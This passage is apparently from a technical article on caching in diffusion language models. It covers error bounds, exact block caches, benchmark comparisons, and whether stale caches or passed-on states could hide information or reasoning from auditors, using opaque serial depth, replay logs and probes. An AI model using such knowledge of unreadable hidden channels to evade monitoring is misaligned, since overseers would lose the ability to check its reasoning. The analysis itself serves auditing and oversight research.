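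### When does the error stay bounded?

Errors can build up in all these methods because the network computes new states partly from stale ones. *BlockBatch* (Wu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) proves that periodic refreshes limit this error under a certain condition. Its method decodes the same answer with several block sizes in parallel, lets the parallel versions exchange tokens, and refreshes the caches at fixed intervals.

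They define the error Eₜ as the distance between the stored keys and values and those that a full pass over the current partial sequence would give. The proof makes two assumptions:

After a step that uses the cache: Eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + λ)Eₜ + ε

After a refresh: Eₜ₊₁ ≤ βEₜ + φ, with 0 ≤ β < 1

An ordinary step can thus magnify the existing error by a factor of 1 + λ and add at most ε. A refresh shrinks the error to a fraction β of its size and may leave a small remainder φ. With R ordinary steps between refreshes, the error stays bounded if

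ρ = β(1 + λ)ᴿ < 1

In the long run, the error just after a refresh is then at most c / (1 − ρ), where c = βε Σᵢ (1 + λ)ⁱ + φ and i runs from 0 to R − 1.

With invented values of λ = 0.05, β = 0.2 and φ = 0, a refresh every 16 steps gives ρ = 0.44. The error just after a refresh then settles at no more than 8.4ε, but it can grow to about 42ε before the next refresh. A refresh every 64 steps gives ρ = 4.5, for which the proof provides no bound.

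If a refresh recomputes everything from the text, as in EntropyCache's full passes and at Fast-dLLM's block boundaries, β and φ are both zero. The condition then holds for any interval, because every refresh removes the whole error. The result is more informative for methods whose refreshes rely on stale states, such as dLLM-Cache and Elastic-Cache. For these, β is above zero, and nobody has shown that it is below one.

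Quantisation, or storing the cache with fewer bits per number, would add a second kind of error. Rounding would increase ε and leave a remainder φ after every refresh. Older states and coarser rounding would both increase the total error, but refreshing more often would reduce only the part caused by age.

Wu, Shih and colleagues present the result as conditional, and give no measured values for λ, β or ε with their proof. Some bound on the error is easy to obtain, because the network normalises its vectors before computing keys and values, which limits how large the keys, the values and therefore the error can grow. Whether the bound is small enough to leave the output unchanged depends on the unmeasured values. The error also excludes the effects of tokens already chosen, which refreshing the cache cannot undo.

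Two of their experiments give indirect evidence about the assumptions. They tracked the cache through a run on one HumanEval problem and found that ordinary steps changed it slightly, while full refreshes changed it a lot. A full refresh changes the cache by exactly the error that has built up, so the large changes mean that the cache had drifted considerably between refreshes.

They also varied the interval between refreshes from 4 to 128 steps. Dream's accuracy on GSM8K was 78.0% with intervals of four and eight, and between 73.0% and 75.2% with longer ones. LLaDA's stayed between 77.0% and 78.8% up to an interval of 64 and fell to 75.2% at 128. On this benchmark, LLaDA could thus reuse much older states than Dream with little loss of accuracy, and neither model's accuracy collapsed even at the longest interval.

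## When is a cache exact instead of approximate?

LLaDA and Dream need approximate caches because every position attends to every other. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) describes most caches for diffusion models as retrofits that approximate full attention with little or no training. Its exception is models trained with block-wise causal attention. These models can still fill the positions of a block in any order, but a finished block never attends to later text, so its keys and values depend only on finished text and never need a refresh.

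### A small attention mask

Suppose a sequence has six positions in three blocks of two. Positions 1 and 2 hold the prompt, positions 3 and 4 hold a finished block, and the sampler is filling positions 5 and 6. In the table, a 1 means its row's position can attend to its column's position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
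| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In LLaDA, every entry would be 1. In an autoregressive model, every entry above the diagonal would be 0.

When the sampler decodes position 5, the keys and values at positions 1 to 4 stay the same in every layer because those positions do not attend to position 5. Caching is exact in autoregressive models for the same reason, except that the argument there applies to single tokens instead of blocks.

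Generating text in blocks is not enough to make a cache exact. LLaDA's sampler often works block by block, but the model was trained with attention over the whole sequence. *Encoder-Decoder Diffusion Language Models for Efficient Training and Inference* (Arriola, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that LLaDA therefore needs an approximate cache.

Block-wise causal attention also gives up some advantages of diffusion models. *Set Diffusion* (2026) notes that the sampler must finish each block before it starts the next, which limits parallel decoding and makes it harder to fill gaps in the middle of a text.

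### The last step of a block

Even with this mask, the keys and values from a block's last denoising step are not exact. Suppose the sampler fills a block of 32 positions in eight steps, four tokens at a time. In the eighth step, the network computes keys and values from an input that contains 28 tokens and four mask symbols. The sampler replaces those four masks afterwards, so the keys and values don't reflect the last four tokens.

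If the program stored these vectors, the last four tokens would be missing from the cache. The same error made dKV-Cache's accuracy collapse without its one-step delay. Here the error would last for the rest of the answer, because an exact cache is never refreshed.

An extra pass over the finished block solves the problem. The block then takes nine passes instead of eight, but the extra one processes only 32 positions because the cache already holds everything before them. A program could instead process the finished block in the same pass as the first step of the next block, which would avoid a separate run of the network but not the computation.

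After a pass that recomputes the cache from the finished text, the text alone is enough to rebuild the whole cache. Without that pass, the cache depends on which positions the sampler decoded last, which the finished text doesn't show.

### Block Diffusion

Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, developed the training method on which most later models of this kind build. Their model predicts blocks from left to right and uses masked diffusion inside each one:

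log p(x) = Σ_b log p(xᵇ | x^{<b})

Here xᵇ is the text of block b and x^{<b} is everything before it. After filling a block, the sampling algorithm makes the extra pass, running the network on the finished tokens and adding the resulting keys and values to the cache. Inside an unfinished block, the network recomputes every position at every step, so the caching is exact. The published algorithm for the original Block Diffusion includes this cache, although Lou and colleagues write that the method used none.

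Training takes more compute than for an ordinary diffusion model. To learn to fill block 3, the network needs blocks 1 and 2 as clean text, but to learn to fill block 2, it needs that block partly masked. Every token must therefore pass through the network twice. Arriola and colleagues join the masked and clean copies into one sequence of double length and use an attention mask that lets each masked block attend to itself and to the clean copies of earlier blocks. This was 20–25% faster than two separate passes and kept the compute below twice that of ordinary diffusion training.

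Training used the ordinary method for the first 850,000 steps and blocks only for the last 150,000. If a block step takes at most twice as much compute as an ordinary one, the whole run takes at most 15% more than the same number of ordinary steps.

The models were small, with 110 million parameters. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the block model with four-token blocks reached a perplexity of 20.73 (lower means better prediction). An ordinary masked diffusion model reached 22.98 and an autoregressive one 17.54. The block model's perplexity rose to 21.68 with eight-token blocks and 22.27 with 16-token blocks. It could also generate texts of almost 10,000 tokens, although it was trained on sequences of 1,024.

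### Fast-dLLM v2

*Fast-dLLM v2* converts an existing autoregressive model, Qwen2.5, into a block diffusion model with 32-token blocks. Autoregressive models already attend only backwards, so this conversion changes the model much less than Dream's did. Converting the 7-billion-parameter version took 12 hours on 64 data-centre graphics cards and about 1.3 billion training tokens, compared with 580 billion tokens for Dream.

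The exact cache holds keys and values only from finished blocks. Once a block has no masks left, the network processes it again, and the program stores the new keys and values. Because the model predicts each token from the position before it, this pass also predicts the first token of the next block. If the prompt ends partway through a block, the prompt's last tokens share that block with the first masks, so their keys and values enter the exact cache only when the block is complete.

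Fast-dLLM v2 can use the original Fast-dLLM's approximate DualCache within the unfinished block. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this as a hierarchy, with finished blocks as read-only context and DualCache used for the active block. The program divides the block's 32 positions into four sub-blocks of eight. It processes the whole block until the first token of the current sub-block is in place, and then recomputes only those eight positions. If it decodes one token per step, the keys and values of the other 24 positions can be up to seven steps old. The extra pass replaces them all, so none remain after the block is finished.

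This inner cache had no visible effect on accuracy. It made little difference to speed for small batches but sped up batches of 32 texts considerably.

The developers call the conversion "lossless", and the average score supports this claim. The 7-billion-parameter model averages 60.3, compared with 59.6 for Qwen2.5 after ordinary training on the same data. But four of the nine scores in that average are for programming, because it includes two versions each of HumanEval and MBPP.

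| Benchmark | Qwen2.5, same data (%) | Fast-dLLM v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 52.4 | 63.4 |
| MBPP | 57.1 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 84.1 | 83.7 |
| MATH | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| IFEval | 69.5 | 61.4 |
| MMLU | 68.6 | 66.6 |
| GPQA | 34.2 | 31.9 |

On the five benchmarks that don't test programming, the average fell from 65.7 to 61.0. The ten-point loss on MATH is larger than most losses from approximate caching. These scores come from decoding one token per step. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, speed on GSM8K rose from 39.1 to 101.7 tokens per second with a slight loss of accuracy, and the model was about 2.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5.

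Another test shows how closely the weights depend on the attention mask. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 62.0% on GSM8K with eight-token sub-blocks inside its usual 32-token blocks, but 58.5% when the blocks themselves were only eight tokens long. The network had learned to attend to all 32 positions in a block, including those with masked tokens, and the smaller blocks hid some of them.

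### CDLM

*CDLM* (consistency diffusion language models; Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from Dream and LLaDA instead of an autoregressive model. The original model, with full attention, acts as a teacher and generates answers one token per step. A copy with block-wise causal attention learns to predict several tokens at once, as the teacher would have filled them in. Training took 8 hours for Dream and 16 for LLaDA on four data-centre GPUs.

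The program reuses the keys and values of the prompt and finished blocks, and recomputes the current 32-token block at every step. Together AI's *Consistency diffusion language models* (2026), a summary of the work, calls the cache exact for finished blocks. That is true only if the network processes each block again after its last token is filled in, which Kim and colleagues do not specify in their description of inference.

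The table compares CDLM with the original Fast-dLLM, using DualCache and the threshold rule. It gives accuracy in per cent, with seconds per answer in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Plain | Fast-dLLM | CDLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream, GSM8K | 79.1 (23.5) | 77.3 (2.5) | 78.8 (2.1) |
| Dream, MATH | 38.0 (21.9) | 37.4 (3.7) | 32.4 (2.9) |
| Dream, HumanEval | 48.2 (13.4) | 46.3 (2.5) | 50.0 (2.2) |
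| Dream, MBPP | 51.8 (21.7) | 53.4 (1.9) | 53.0 (1.5) |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 77.1 (28.3) | 76.5 (4.2) | 73.9 (3.3) |
| LLaDA, MATH | 24.1 (25.7) | 32.5 (5.0) | 28.3 (4.2) |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 37.8 (11.3) | 36.0 (4.2) | 40.2 (1.9) |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 40.8 (11.4) | 35.0 (3.4) | 38.4 (3.2) |

CDLM was faster in all eight tests, but its accuracy was lower than Fast-dLLM's in four of them. An exact cache matches what the same model would recompute, but this doesn't guarantee that the retrained model is as good as the one it replaced. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the small training sets of 7,500 prompts for Dream and 15,000 for LLaDA. When LLaDA was trained on only the first 7,500 prompts, its GSM8K score fell to 72.1%. Their tests don't separate the effect of the new attention mask from that of the training data.

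Much of CDLM's speed comes from taking fewer steps. Plain Dream, when limited to 48 steps on GSM8K, needed 4.4 seconds per answer and was only 41.8% accurate. CDLM took 44 steps and 2.1 seconds, so caching and stopping early at the end of the text together account for roughly a factor of two.

The new attention mask also removes information about the answer's length. In plain Dream, the network can use the mask tokens after the current block to infer how much space is left, but CDLM cannot attend to them. CDLM's HumanEval answers averaged 97 tokens, compared with 207 for plain Dream. Kim and colleagues suggest that the missing information is one reason for such differences.

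### A separate encoder for finished text

In the models above, one network both represents the finished text and fills in the masks. E2D2, a design by Arriola, Schiff and colleagues, splits these jobs between an encoder and a decoder. The large encoder processes finished text and stores its keys and values. The smaller decoder fills the current block, attending to both the encoder's output and the block itself. When the block is complete, the encoder processes it once and extends the cache. The extra pass is therefore part of the design, and the decoder recomputes its block at every step without approximation.

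The mathematics model has 28 encoder layers and 14 decoder layers, and it generates blocks of four tokens. At one token per step, each block takes 28 + 4 × 14 = 84 layer passes. A single 28-layer network would need 5 × 28 = 140, for four denoising steps and the extra pass.

Training also takes half as much computation as Block Diffusion for the same total number of layers, because the clean copy of the text goes only through the encoder and the masked copy only through the decoder. In practice, a 12-layer version trained about 40% faster.

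Qwen3, an autoregressive model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 47.9% on GSM8K at 103 tokens per second when fine-tuned as an E2D2 model. A 21-layer version trained with Block Diffusion scored 33.2% at 87 tokens per second. Ordinary autoregressive training gave 66.6% at 94 tokens per second, so E2D2 was about 10% faster but 18.7 percentage points less accurate. E2D2's score fell from 50.1% with blocks of two tokens to 20.9% with blocks of 32.

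### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma (2026) adapts an autoregressive Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. It starts each stretch of text, called a canvas, from random tokens instead of masks, and it can change any of them until the canvas is finished. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), the network processes the prompt once, before denoising begins, and keeps the prompt's keys and values fixed while it works on the canvas.

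DiffusionGemma's cached prompt vectors never become stale, unlike the fixed prompt vectors in dKV-Cache's Prefill variant. DiffusionGemma computes them without the canvas, so recomputing them later would give the same result. When a canvas is finished, its tokens join the prompt, and the network processes them as finished text before it begins the next canvas. The model also passes information about its predictions from one step to the next, but this is separate from the cache.

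Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2026) found in *RES* that waiting for a whole canvas to finish before caching it wastes computation. After 20 steps, more than half of the positions on average already held their final tokens, yet the network still recomputed them. Their sampler moves a run of accepted tokens at the start of the canvas into the cache as soon as the run is long enough. Across seven benchmarks, this raised tokens per pass from 19.3 to 25.5 but lowered average accuracy from 80.7% to 78.8%.

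Freezing tokens too early can do much more damage. Pynadath and colleagues tested freezing each token as soon as the sampler accepted it. At the default setting, 97–99% of accepted positions never changed anyway. When they let the sampler accept less certain tokens, accuracy fell to about 20% with freezing but stayed near 70% without it. They simulated this without moving individual tokens into the cache, so the loss came from being unable to correct mistakes, not from stale keys and values.

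### Models and serving systems in late 2026

| System | Exact cache | Inside the unfinished block | Extra pass after each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Diffusion | finished blocks | recomputed at each step | yes |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | finished blocks, including those of the prompt | approximate cache, optional | yes, and it predicts the next token |
| CDLM | prompt and finished blocks | recomputed at each step | not specified |
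| E2D2 | prompt and finished blocks | recomputed by the decoder | yes, by the encoder |
| DiffusionGemma | prompt and finished canvases | recomputed at each step | yes, as part of the new prompt |

Newer open models have largely moved to exact caches between blocks. *MAGE* (2026) lists Fast-dLLM v2, SDAR and LLaDA 2.0 as models with exact block caches, and describes adapting an autoregressive model as the more common way to build such a model. The original LLaDA, by contrast, was the standard test model for approximate caching.

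Exact caches also change what limits speed. Kim and colleagues calculated how many arithmetic operations a model performs per byte moved from memory when it handles one text at a time: about 1 for an autoregressive model, 31 for a block model with 32-token blocks and 439 for plain LLaDA. Plain LLaDA is therefore limited by arithmetic, while a block model handling a single text spends most of its time moving data from memory. On long texts, much of that time goes to reading the cache, which is the problem *MAGE* addresses.

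Some methods add new approximations on top of an exact cache. *FlashBlock* (2026) observes that a block model attends to the whole cache at every step, often with similar results, and proposes reusing those attention results between steps. The keys and values of finished blocks remain exact, but the reused results were computed with earlier queries. Liang and colleagues likewise reused old states when they tested a delayed cache on SDAR, a model whose finished blocks have an exact cache.

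Work on serving and hardware still deals with approximate caches. *Sangam*, a system for running diffusion models on software built for autoregressive ones, describes the methods of Fast-dLLM and dKV-Cache and calls keys and values stable enough for "approximately lossless caching". Lou and colleagues designed a chip around Fast-dLLM's two caches. They measured LLaDA's speed using dInfer, a framework for running diffusion models, and components from vLLM, a widely used serving system. Their tests included DualCache, so this software can also run approximate caches. Research on fully bidirectional models continues too, and in October 2026 Jin and colleagues published a method for learning which positions to recompute.

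People therefore still generally use the approximate methods of 2025 to speed up LLaDA, Dream and other models with full attention. In the newer block models, these methods apply only inside the unfinished block, where using them is optional. An old state in LLaDA can last for hundreds of steps under some caching rules, whereas in Fast-dLLM v2 it lasts only until the block is complete.

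## What does a stale cache hold that the visible text does not?

For each position in the text, LLaDA's cache stores about a quarter of a million times as many bits as are needed to identify the token there. But anyone who has the text and the model's weights can recompute nearly all of the cache's contents, or all of them under some caching methods.

### Capacity

Each of LLaDA's 32 layers produces a key and a value for every position, and Nie and colleagues list dimensions that make each of these vectors 4,096 numbers long. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values of one position take up

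2 × 32 × 4,096 × 16 = 4,194,304 bits

or about 4.2 million. Naming the token there takes about 17. For a 256-token answer, the keys and values fill 134 megabytes and the text about 540 bytes. dLLM-Cache stores two sublayer outputs as well, which Liu and colleagues also keep at 16 bits per number, so it needs 8.4 million bits per position.

These figures are upper limits on what the memory could hold, and the network seems to need much less. Lou and colleagues found that 4-bit storage of LLaDA's keys and values was stable if the program first evened out the components with unusually large values. That alone reduces the capacity to about a million bits per position.

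Even a large cache can hold no information beyond the text. LLaMA3 8B stores about a million bits per token, but its cache is exact, so anyone with the text and the weights can rebuild every number in it. The extra information in a stale cache is the uncertainty an observer would still have about its contents after seeing the text. That uncertainty depends on whether the observer has seen every partial sequence or only the latest one.

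### An observer with a complete log

The papers that introduced these caches do not analyse them in this way. The argument below is an inference from how the methods work.

In a full pass, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) points out, two-way attention makes every token's keys and values depend on the entire input sequence, including the masks. They depend on nothing else that varies during a run, because the weights are fixed and the network draws no random numbers. A step that uses a cache has one further input, the cache left by the previous step. If xₜ is the partial sequence at step t and Cₜ is the cache after that step, then

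Cₜ = G(Cₜ₋₁, xₜ), with C₀ empty

where G stands for one run of the network together with the rule for replacing old entries. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

Cₜ = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The partial sequences and the refresh rule therefore determine the whole cache. In information theory notation, H(Cₜ | x₁, …, xₜ) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. An observer who has the weights and a complete log learns nothing new from the cache.

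Adaptive refreshing does not change this. EntropyCache refreshes after uncertain predictions, and Elastic-Cache refreshes after changes in attention. Both signals come from the same network runs, so the observer can recompute them too. If the sampler draws tokens at random, the results appear in the next partial sequence.

When the sampler decodes one token per step, logging each token's position and identity takes at most 25 bits per step, or 800 bytes for a 256-step run. An auditor can regenerate the full 134 megabytes by repeating the run from this log.

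A replay may not match the original exactly, because graphics cards can round differently depending on the software and on how many texts they process together. The mismatch could be larger with dLLM-Cache, because rounding errors can determine which of the unchanged positions it recomputes. It would help an auditor to log which positions those are, too.

### An observer who sees only the current text

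Now suppose the observer knows the prompt, the weights, the block boundaries and the latest partial sequence, but has no log. Since LLaDA's sampler never changes a decoded token, every earlier partial sequence is the current one with some tokens turned back into masks. The observer needs only the order in which the sampler decoded the tokens to reconstruct the history.

A block of 32 tokens, decoded one at a time, allows 32! orders, so the missing information is at most

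log₂(32!) ≈ 118 bits

The limit is 3.7 bits per token, for positions whose keys and values take up 134 million bits. It is lower earlier in the block, and after 16 tokens it is log₂(16!), or about 44 bits in total.

Decoding exactly four tokens per step lowers the limit to 81 bits, because the order within each group of four no longer matters. Fast-dLLM's confidence threshold lets the number of tokens vary from step to step, which raises the limit to about 134 bits. If a cache also depends on the order within earlier blocks, the blocks' limits add up, so eight blocks of 32 tokens, decoded one token at a time, give 941 bits. Decoding a 256-token answer one token at a time without blocks would give 1,684 bits.

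These limits treat every order as equally likely, but real orders are much more predictable. Jiang and colleagues found that the sampler usually decodes a token close to the previous one. In its standard form, LLaDA's confidence-based sampler uses no randomness, so an observer who knows the prompt and settings could rerun it and recover the order as well. The order can therefore add information only when the sampler makes random choices or the observer doesn't know the prompt and settings.

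### How long each method keeps old states

Most caches depend on only part of the decoding order. Fast-dLLM's cache holds no information beyond what the visible text provides. Everything the network reads from the cache while decoding a block comes from the full pass at the start of the block, and anyone can reconstruct the input to that pass by masking the current block again. Two runs that decode a block in different orders but reach the same partial sequence therefore have the same cache, and they continue in the same way if they use the same sampling rule.

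dKV-Cache-Decode does depend on recent history, because it stores each token's keys and values at a different step. With a full pass every eight steps and one token per step, the observer needs to know which seven tokens came last and in what order. In a block of 32, this is at most log₂(32!/25!), or about 34 bits.

The next table compares the methods. Age is the number of steps between computing a vector and reading it for the last time. It is based on the refresh settings in the original papers. The last column gives the most that someone who sees only the current text could be missing, assuming decoded tokens never change.

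| Method | What it reuses | Greatest age | Missing from the current text |
|---|---|---|---|
| dKV-Cache-Decode | keys and values of the prompt and decoded tokens | 7 steps on LLaDA, 3 on Dream | order of decoding since the last full pass |
| dKV-Cache-Greedy | keys and values outside a small window | 1 step | which token came last |
| dKV-Cache, Prefill and PD | prompt keys and values | the whole run | nothing, for the prompt vectors |
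| Fast-dLLM | keys and values outside the current block, or only those before it | 31 steps, for 32-token blocks and one token per step | nothing |
| dLLM-Cache | keys, values and sublayer outputs | up to 99 steps for the prompt and 7 for the answer | order of decoding since the last step that refreshed both prompt and answer |
| Elastic-Cache | states outside the sliding window | no fixed limit | order of decoding since the start |
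| d2Cache | keys and values of unselected positions | no fixed limit | order of decoding since the start |
| EntropyCache | keys and values of the prompt and older decoded tokens | no fixed limit, but ends at the next full pass | order of decoding since the last full pass |
| Exact block caches | keys and values of finished blocks | the rest of the answer | nothing |

A vector's age is a poor guide to how much history it contains. The prompt vectors in dKV-Cache's Prefill variant last for the whole run but contain none of its history. Exact block caches also keep states for a long time. As *Mask-Guided KV Cache Eviction in Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, these entries take up more memory as the text grows but never become stale.

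dLLM-Cache shows that recently computed vectors can depend on much older text. When it refreshes only the answer, the network computes the new answer states partly from old prompt states, and it may have computed those from still older answer states. The chain ends when the prompt and answer refreshes fall on the same step, because the network then recomputes everything from the current text. With the intervals of 25 and 5 that Liu and colleagues used for the base version of LLaDA on GSM8K, this happens every 25 steps. With 50 and 7, their setting for the instruction-tuned version, it never happens after the first step of a 256-step run, so a trace of an early partial sequence can in principle remain until the end. Drift measurements don't show how strong such a trace would be after many steps.

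### A country, a river and a capital

A small example with invented numbers shows how a stale state can affect the text. Suppose the prompt asks for a European country, the river that runs through its capital, and the capital itself, in that order. The answer has two blocks. The first holds the country and the river, and the second holds the capital and a full stop. Each word is one token, and the model uses Fast-dLLM's DualCache.

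In the first full pass, every position in the answer is masked. At the country's position, the network gives France a probability of 50%, Italy 30% and Spain 20%. At the capital's position, it gives the same probabilities to Paris, Rome and Madrid. The sampler then draws "Italy" from the country's probabilities. The cache still holds the keys and values for the capital's position, which reflect a preference for Paris.

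In the second step, the network has to predict the river. For simplicity, the only candidates are "Tiber" and "Seine", and each value is a single number that favours "Tiber" when positive and "Seine" when negative. The value at "Italy" is 1. The value at the capital's position is the probability of Rome minus that of Paris, so the stored value is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. If the network recomputed this position, it could attend to "Italy" and might give Rome 95% and Paris 5%, for a value of 0.9.

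Suppose the river's position gives half of its attention to the country and 0.3 to the capital, and the values elsewhere are zero. The attention output is then

without a cache: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.77

with DualCache: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.44

If the rest of the network multiplies this number by four and converts it to a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), the results are as follows.

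| | No cache | DualCache |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the capital's position | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Attention output at the river's position | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Probability of "Tiber" | 96% | 85% |
| Probability of "Seine" | 4% | 15% |

A sampler that takes the most likely token writes "Tiber" in both cases, so the old state doesn't change the text. One that draws at random writes "Seine" more than three times as often with the cache. In a longer block, the confidence threshold of 0.9 would also matter, because the sampler could decode "Tiber" immediately without the cache but might have to wait for a later step with it.

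When the first block is complete, a full pass replaces the old state at the capital's position with one computed from "Italy" and the river. After that, the old bias toward Paris can affect the output only through text already written. If the sampler wrote "Seine", the network would have to predict the capital from text that pairs Italy with a French river.

The partial sequence "Italy, [mask]" does not show that Paris was recently the model's top prediction. But anyone with the weights can recover the same stored vectors by masking the first block again and running one full pass. In the information-theoretic sense, then, the cache holds nothing beyond the current text, even though it changed the probability of the next word.

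In the same example, "Italy" would affect the capital's position immediately under dKV-Cache-Decode or EntropyCache, because both recompute every still-masked position at each step. Under d2Cache, it would do so only if the method selected that position for recomputation.

### Traces of overwritten tokens

A standard masked diffusion sampler never changes a decoded token, so a stale cache can hold only a little information that the visible text lacks. If a sampler can replace tokens, earlier passes may have processed tokens that no longer appear in the text.

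Suppose a sampler writes "France", the network caches a state at another position, and the sampler then replaces "France" with "Italy". The cached state may still reflect "France", but masking tokens in the current text cannot recover that word. To reconstruct the state, an observer needs the erased token (17 bits), its position in a 32-token block (5 bits) and the time of the change. If the sampler could rewrite all 32 positions, each lost version of the block could contain up to 542 bits. The limit on lost information would then grow with the number of steps, whereas the limit for the decoding order stops growing once every position has a token. A complete log would still contain all the erased tokens.

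A stale cache can hold traces of an overwritten token only if the sampler overwrites tokens and values cached before the change are reused after it. But the main caching methods for LLaDA and Dream use samplers that keep decoded tokens fixed. Pynadath and colleagues note that researchers have also studied masked samplers that can revise tokens. Adding an approximate cache to such a sampler would make these traces possible.

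In *Flash-dLLM* (2026), the diffusion model drafts several tokens at once and then verifies them. If a method like this kept the keys and values computed from a rejected draft, the cache could contain traces of words that never appeared in the final text. A log would need to include the rejected drafts to account for those traces.

DiffusionGemma often overwrites tokens, but its key-value cache holds no stale entries for them because it stores only the prompt and finished canvases. Many of the overwritten tokens also carry no information about the model's reasoning, because the sampler puts a new random token wherever it does not accept a prediction. Earlier predictions still reach later steps through what Pynadath and colleagues describe as self-conditioning, in which the network receives its own previous prediction as an extra input at each step.

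### Why a reproducible state can still be unreadable

An observer can know everything that determines a state without understanding the state. A 600-digit number determines its prime factors, so the factors add no information in the information-theoretic sense, but a reader who sees only the number doesn't learn them. Similarly, a stored key can contain the result of many layers of computation on text that an observer has read in full. The observer can repeat the computation, but the result is 4.2 million bits per position with no labels to explain what they mean.

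The final output of a replayed full pass is easy to interpret because it gives a probability for every token at every masked position. In the river example, an auditor would see that the model gave Paris 50%. With dLLM-Cache, anyone who can inspect the cache can recover some old predictions without a replay by adding up the stored outputs at a masked position and running the model's output layer on the sum. But later positions attend to keys and values in all 32 layers, not to these probabilities. Those keys and values may contain intermediate results that never affect the prediction at their own position.

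Researchers can look for a fact in such vectors by training a probe, a small network that predicts the fact from the activations. In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what fraction of the answer LLaDA-1.5 or Dream had already decoded. Each probe received only the residual stream at one position and one layer. At every layer of LLaDA-1.5, the probes explained more than half of the variation in this fraction, and they worked almost as well on decoded tokens as on masks. Results for Dream were similar.

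The signal was clearer after averaging. Rulli and colleagues divided the denoising process into 100 stages and averaged the activations at each stage, which removes most of what is specific to one text. When they applied the same probes to these averages, the correlation between the predicted and actual stage was 0.976 for LLaDA-1.5 and 0.962 for Dream.

Since the network computes keys and values from the residual stream, stale ones probably reflect how much of the answer was complete when the network computed them. Under dKV-Cache-Decode, neighbouring entries could then reflect different denoising steps. This is an extrapolation, because Rulli and colleagues did not test cached keys and values. The fraction of decoded tokens is also unusually easy to probe for, because counting the masks in a partial sequence gives the training label. Finding an abandoned plan or an intermediate result would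 be harder, because an investigator would need to know what to look for and have examples of it.

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth, a measure of how much reasoning a model can do out of sight. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides an algorithm for this measure. The bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding autoregressive Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret what DiffusionGemma passes from one step to the next, but only 1.1 times as high if they can. In either case, an auditor with the weights and a complete record of the run could reproduce the information passed between steps.

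## Can reuse make the hidden chain of computation longer?

Reusing a state in the layer that produced it cannot lengthen the chain, however old the state is. The cache carries the state to later steps but never to a lower layer, so no computation passes through more layers than in a single run of the network. Some caching methods avoid this limit by using the network's final output to decide what to recompute at the next step, and some looped models avoid it by letting early layers read cache entries that later layers wrote.

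### Counting hidden steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on its longest path from input to output, so operations that run in parallel do not add to it. Summing 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions but has a depth of only 12, because the circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 2,048 results in pairs, and so on.

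The depth of a network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters, since otherwise a giant lookup table would give every network a small depth. Nobody can find this minimum for a large network in practice, so researchers build one circuit and report its depth as an upper bound.

Opaque serial depth also depends on what people can read, because it measures the longest path from one readable point in a computation to the next. In an autoregressive model, every written token is readable, so the longest path covers a single pass. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth at no more than 4,490 operations. Meta's COCONUT instead feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input. If nobody can read those states, 1,000 such steps give a path through 1,000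 passes.

For text diffusion, they conclude that the opaque serial depth is that of one pass, provided the tokens at each intermediate step count as readable. They argue that each step computes its tokens from the previous step's tokens, so every path reaches readable text after one pass. This is true of plain LLaDA. With a cache, a step also uses activations from earlier steps, and a path through those activations bypasses the latest partial sequence. The conclusion still holds for most caches but needs a different proof.

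### Why same-layer reuse adds no depth

The proof is an inference from how the caching methods work. Let Hˡᵢ(t) be the vector at position i after l layers at step t. The claim is that every path back from this vector reaches a token or mask symbol in some partial sequence within l layers.

For l = 0 the claim holds because H⁰ᵢ(t) is simply the input vector for the symbol at position i.

Suppose the claim holds after l layers, at every position and every step. To compute Hˡ⁺¹ᵢ(t), layer l + 1 uses Hˡᵢ(t) and a key and value for each position j. The network computed that key and value from Hˡⱼ(s), where s is the current step if the entry is new and an earlier step if it comes from the cache. By assumption, Hˡᵢ(t) and every Hˡⱼ(s) are at most l layers away from a partial sequence. Layer l + 1 adds one layer, so the claim also holds after l + 1 layers.

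By induction, LLaDA's predictions are at most 32 layers away from readable text, however old the cached entries are and even if the network computed them from other stale entries.

Elastic-Cache stores the vectors that enter each layer and later restarts from them at the same layer, so the proof covers it too. dLLM-Cache also stores sublayer outputs. Where it reuses the outputs a and f of the attention and feed-forward sublayers from step s, the layer computes

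Hˡ⁺¹ⱼ(t) = Hˡⱼ(t) + aˡ⁺¹ⱼ(s) + fˡ⁺¹ⱼ(s)

The first term is at most l layers from a partial sequence. The other two come from layer l + 1 at an earlier step, so they are at most l + 1 layers from one. The sum is therefore also at most l + 1 layers away. The test that picks positions to recompute compares values within one layer. It adds operations to that layer, but their number does not grow with the number of steps.

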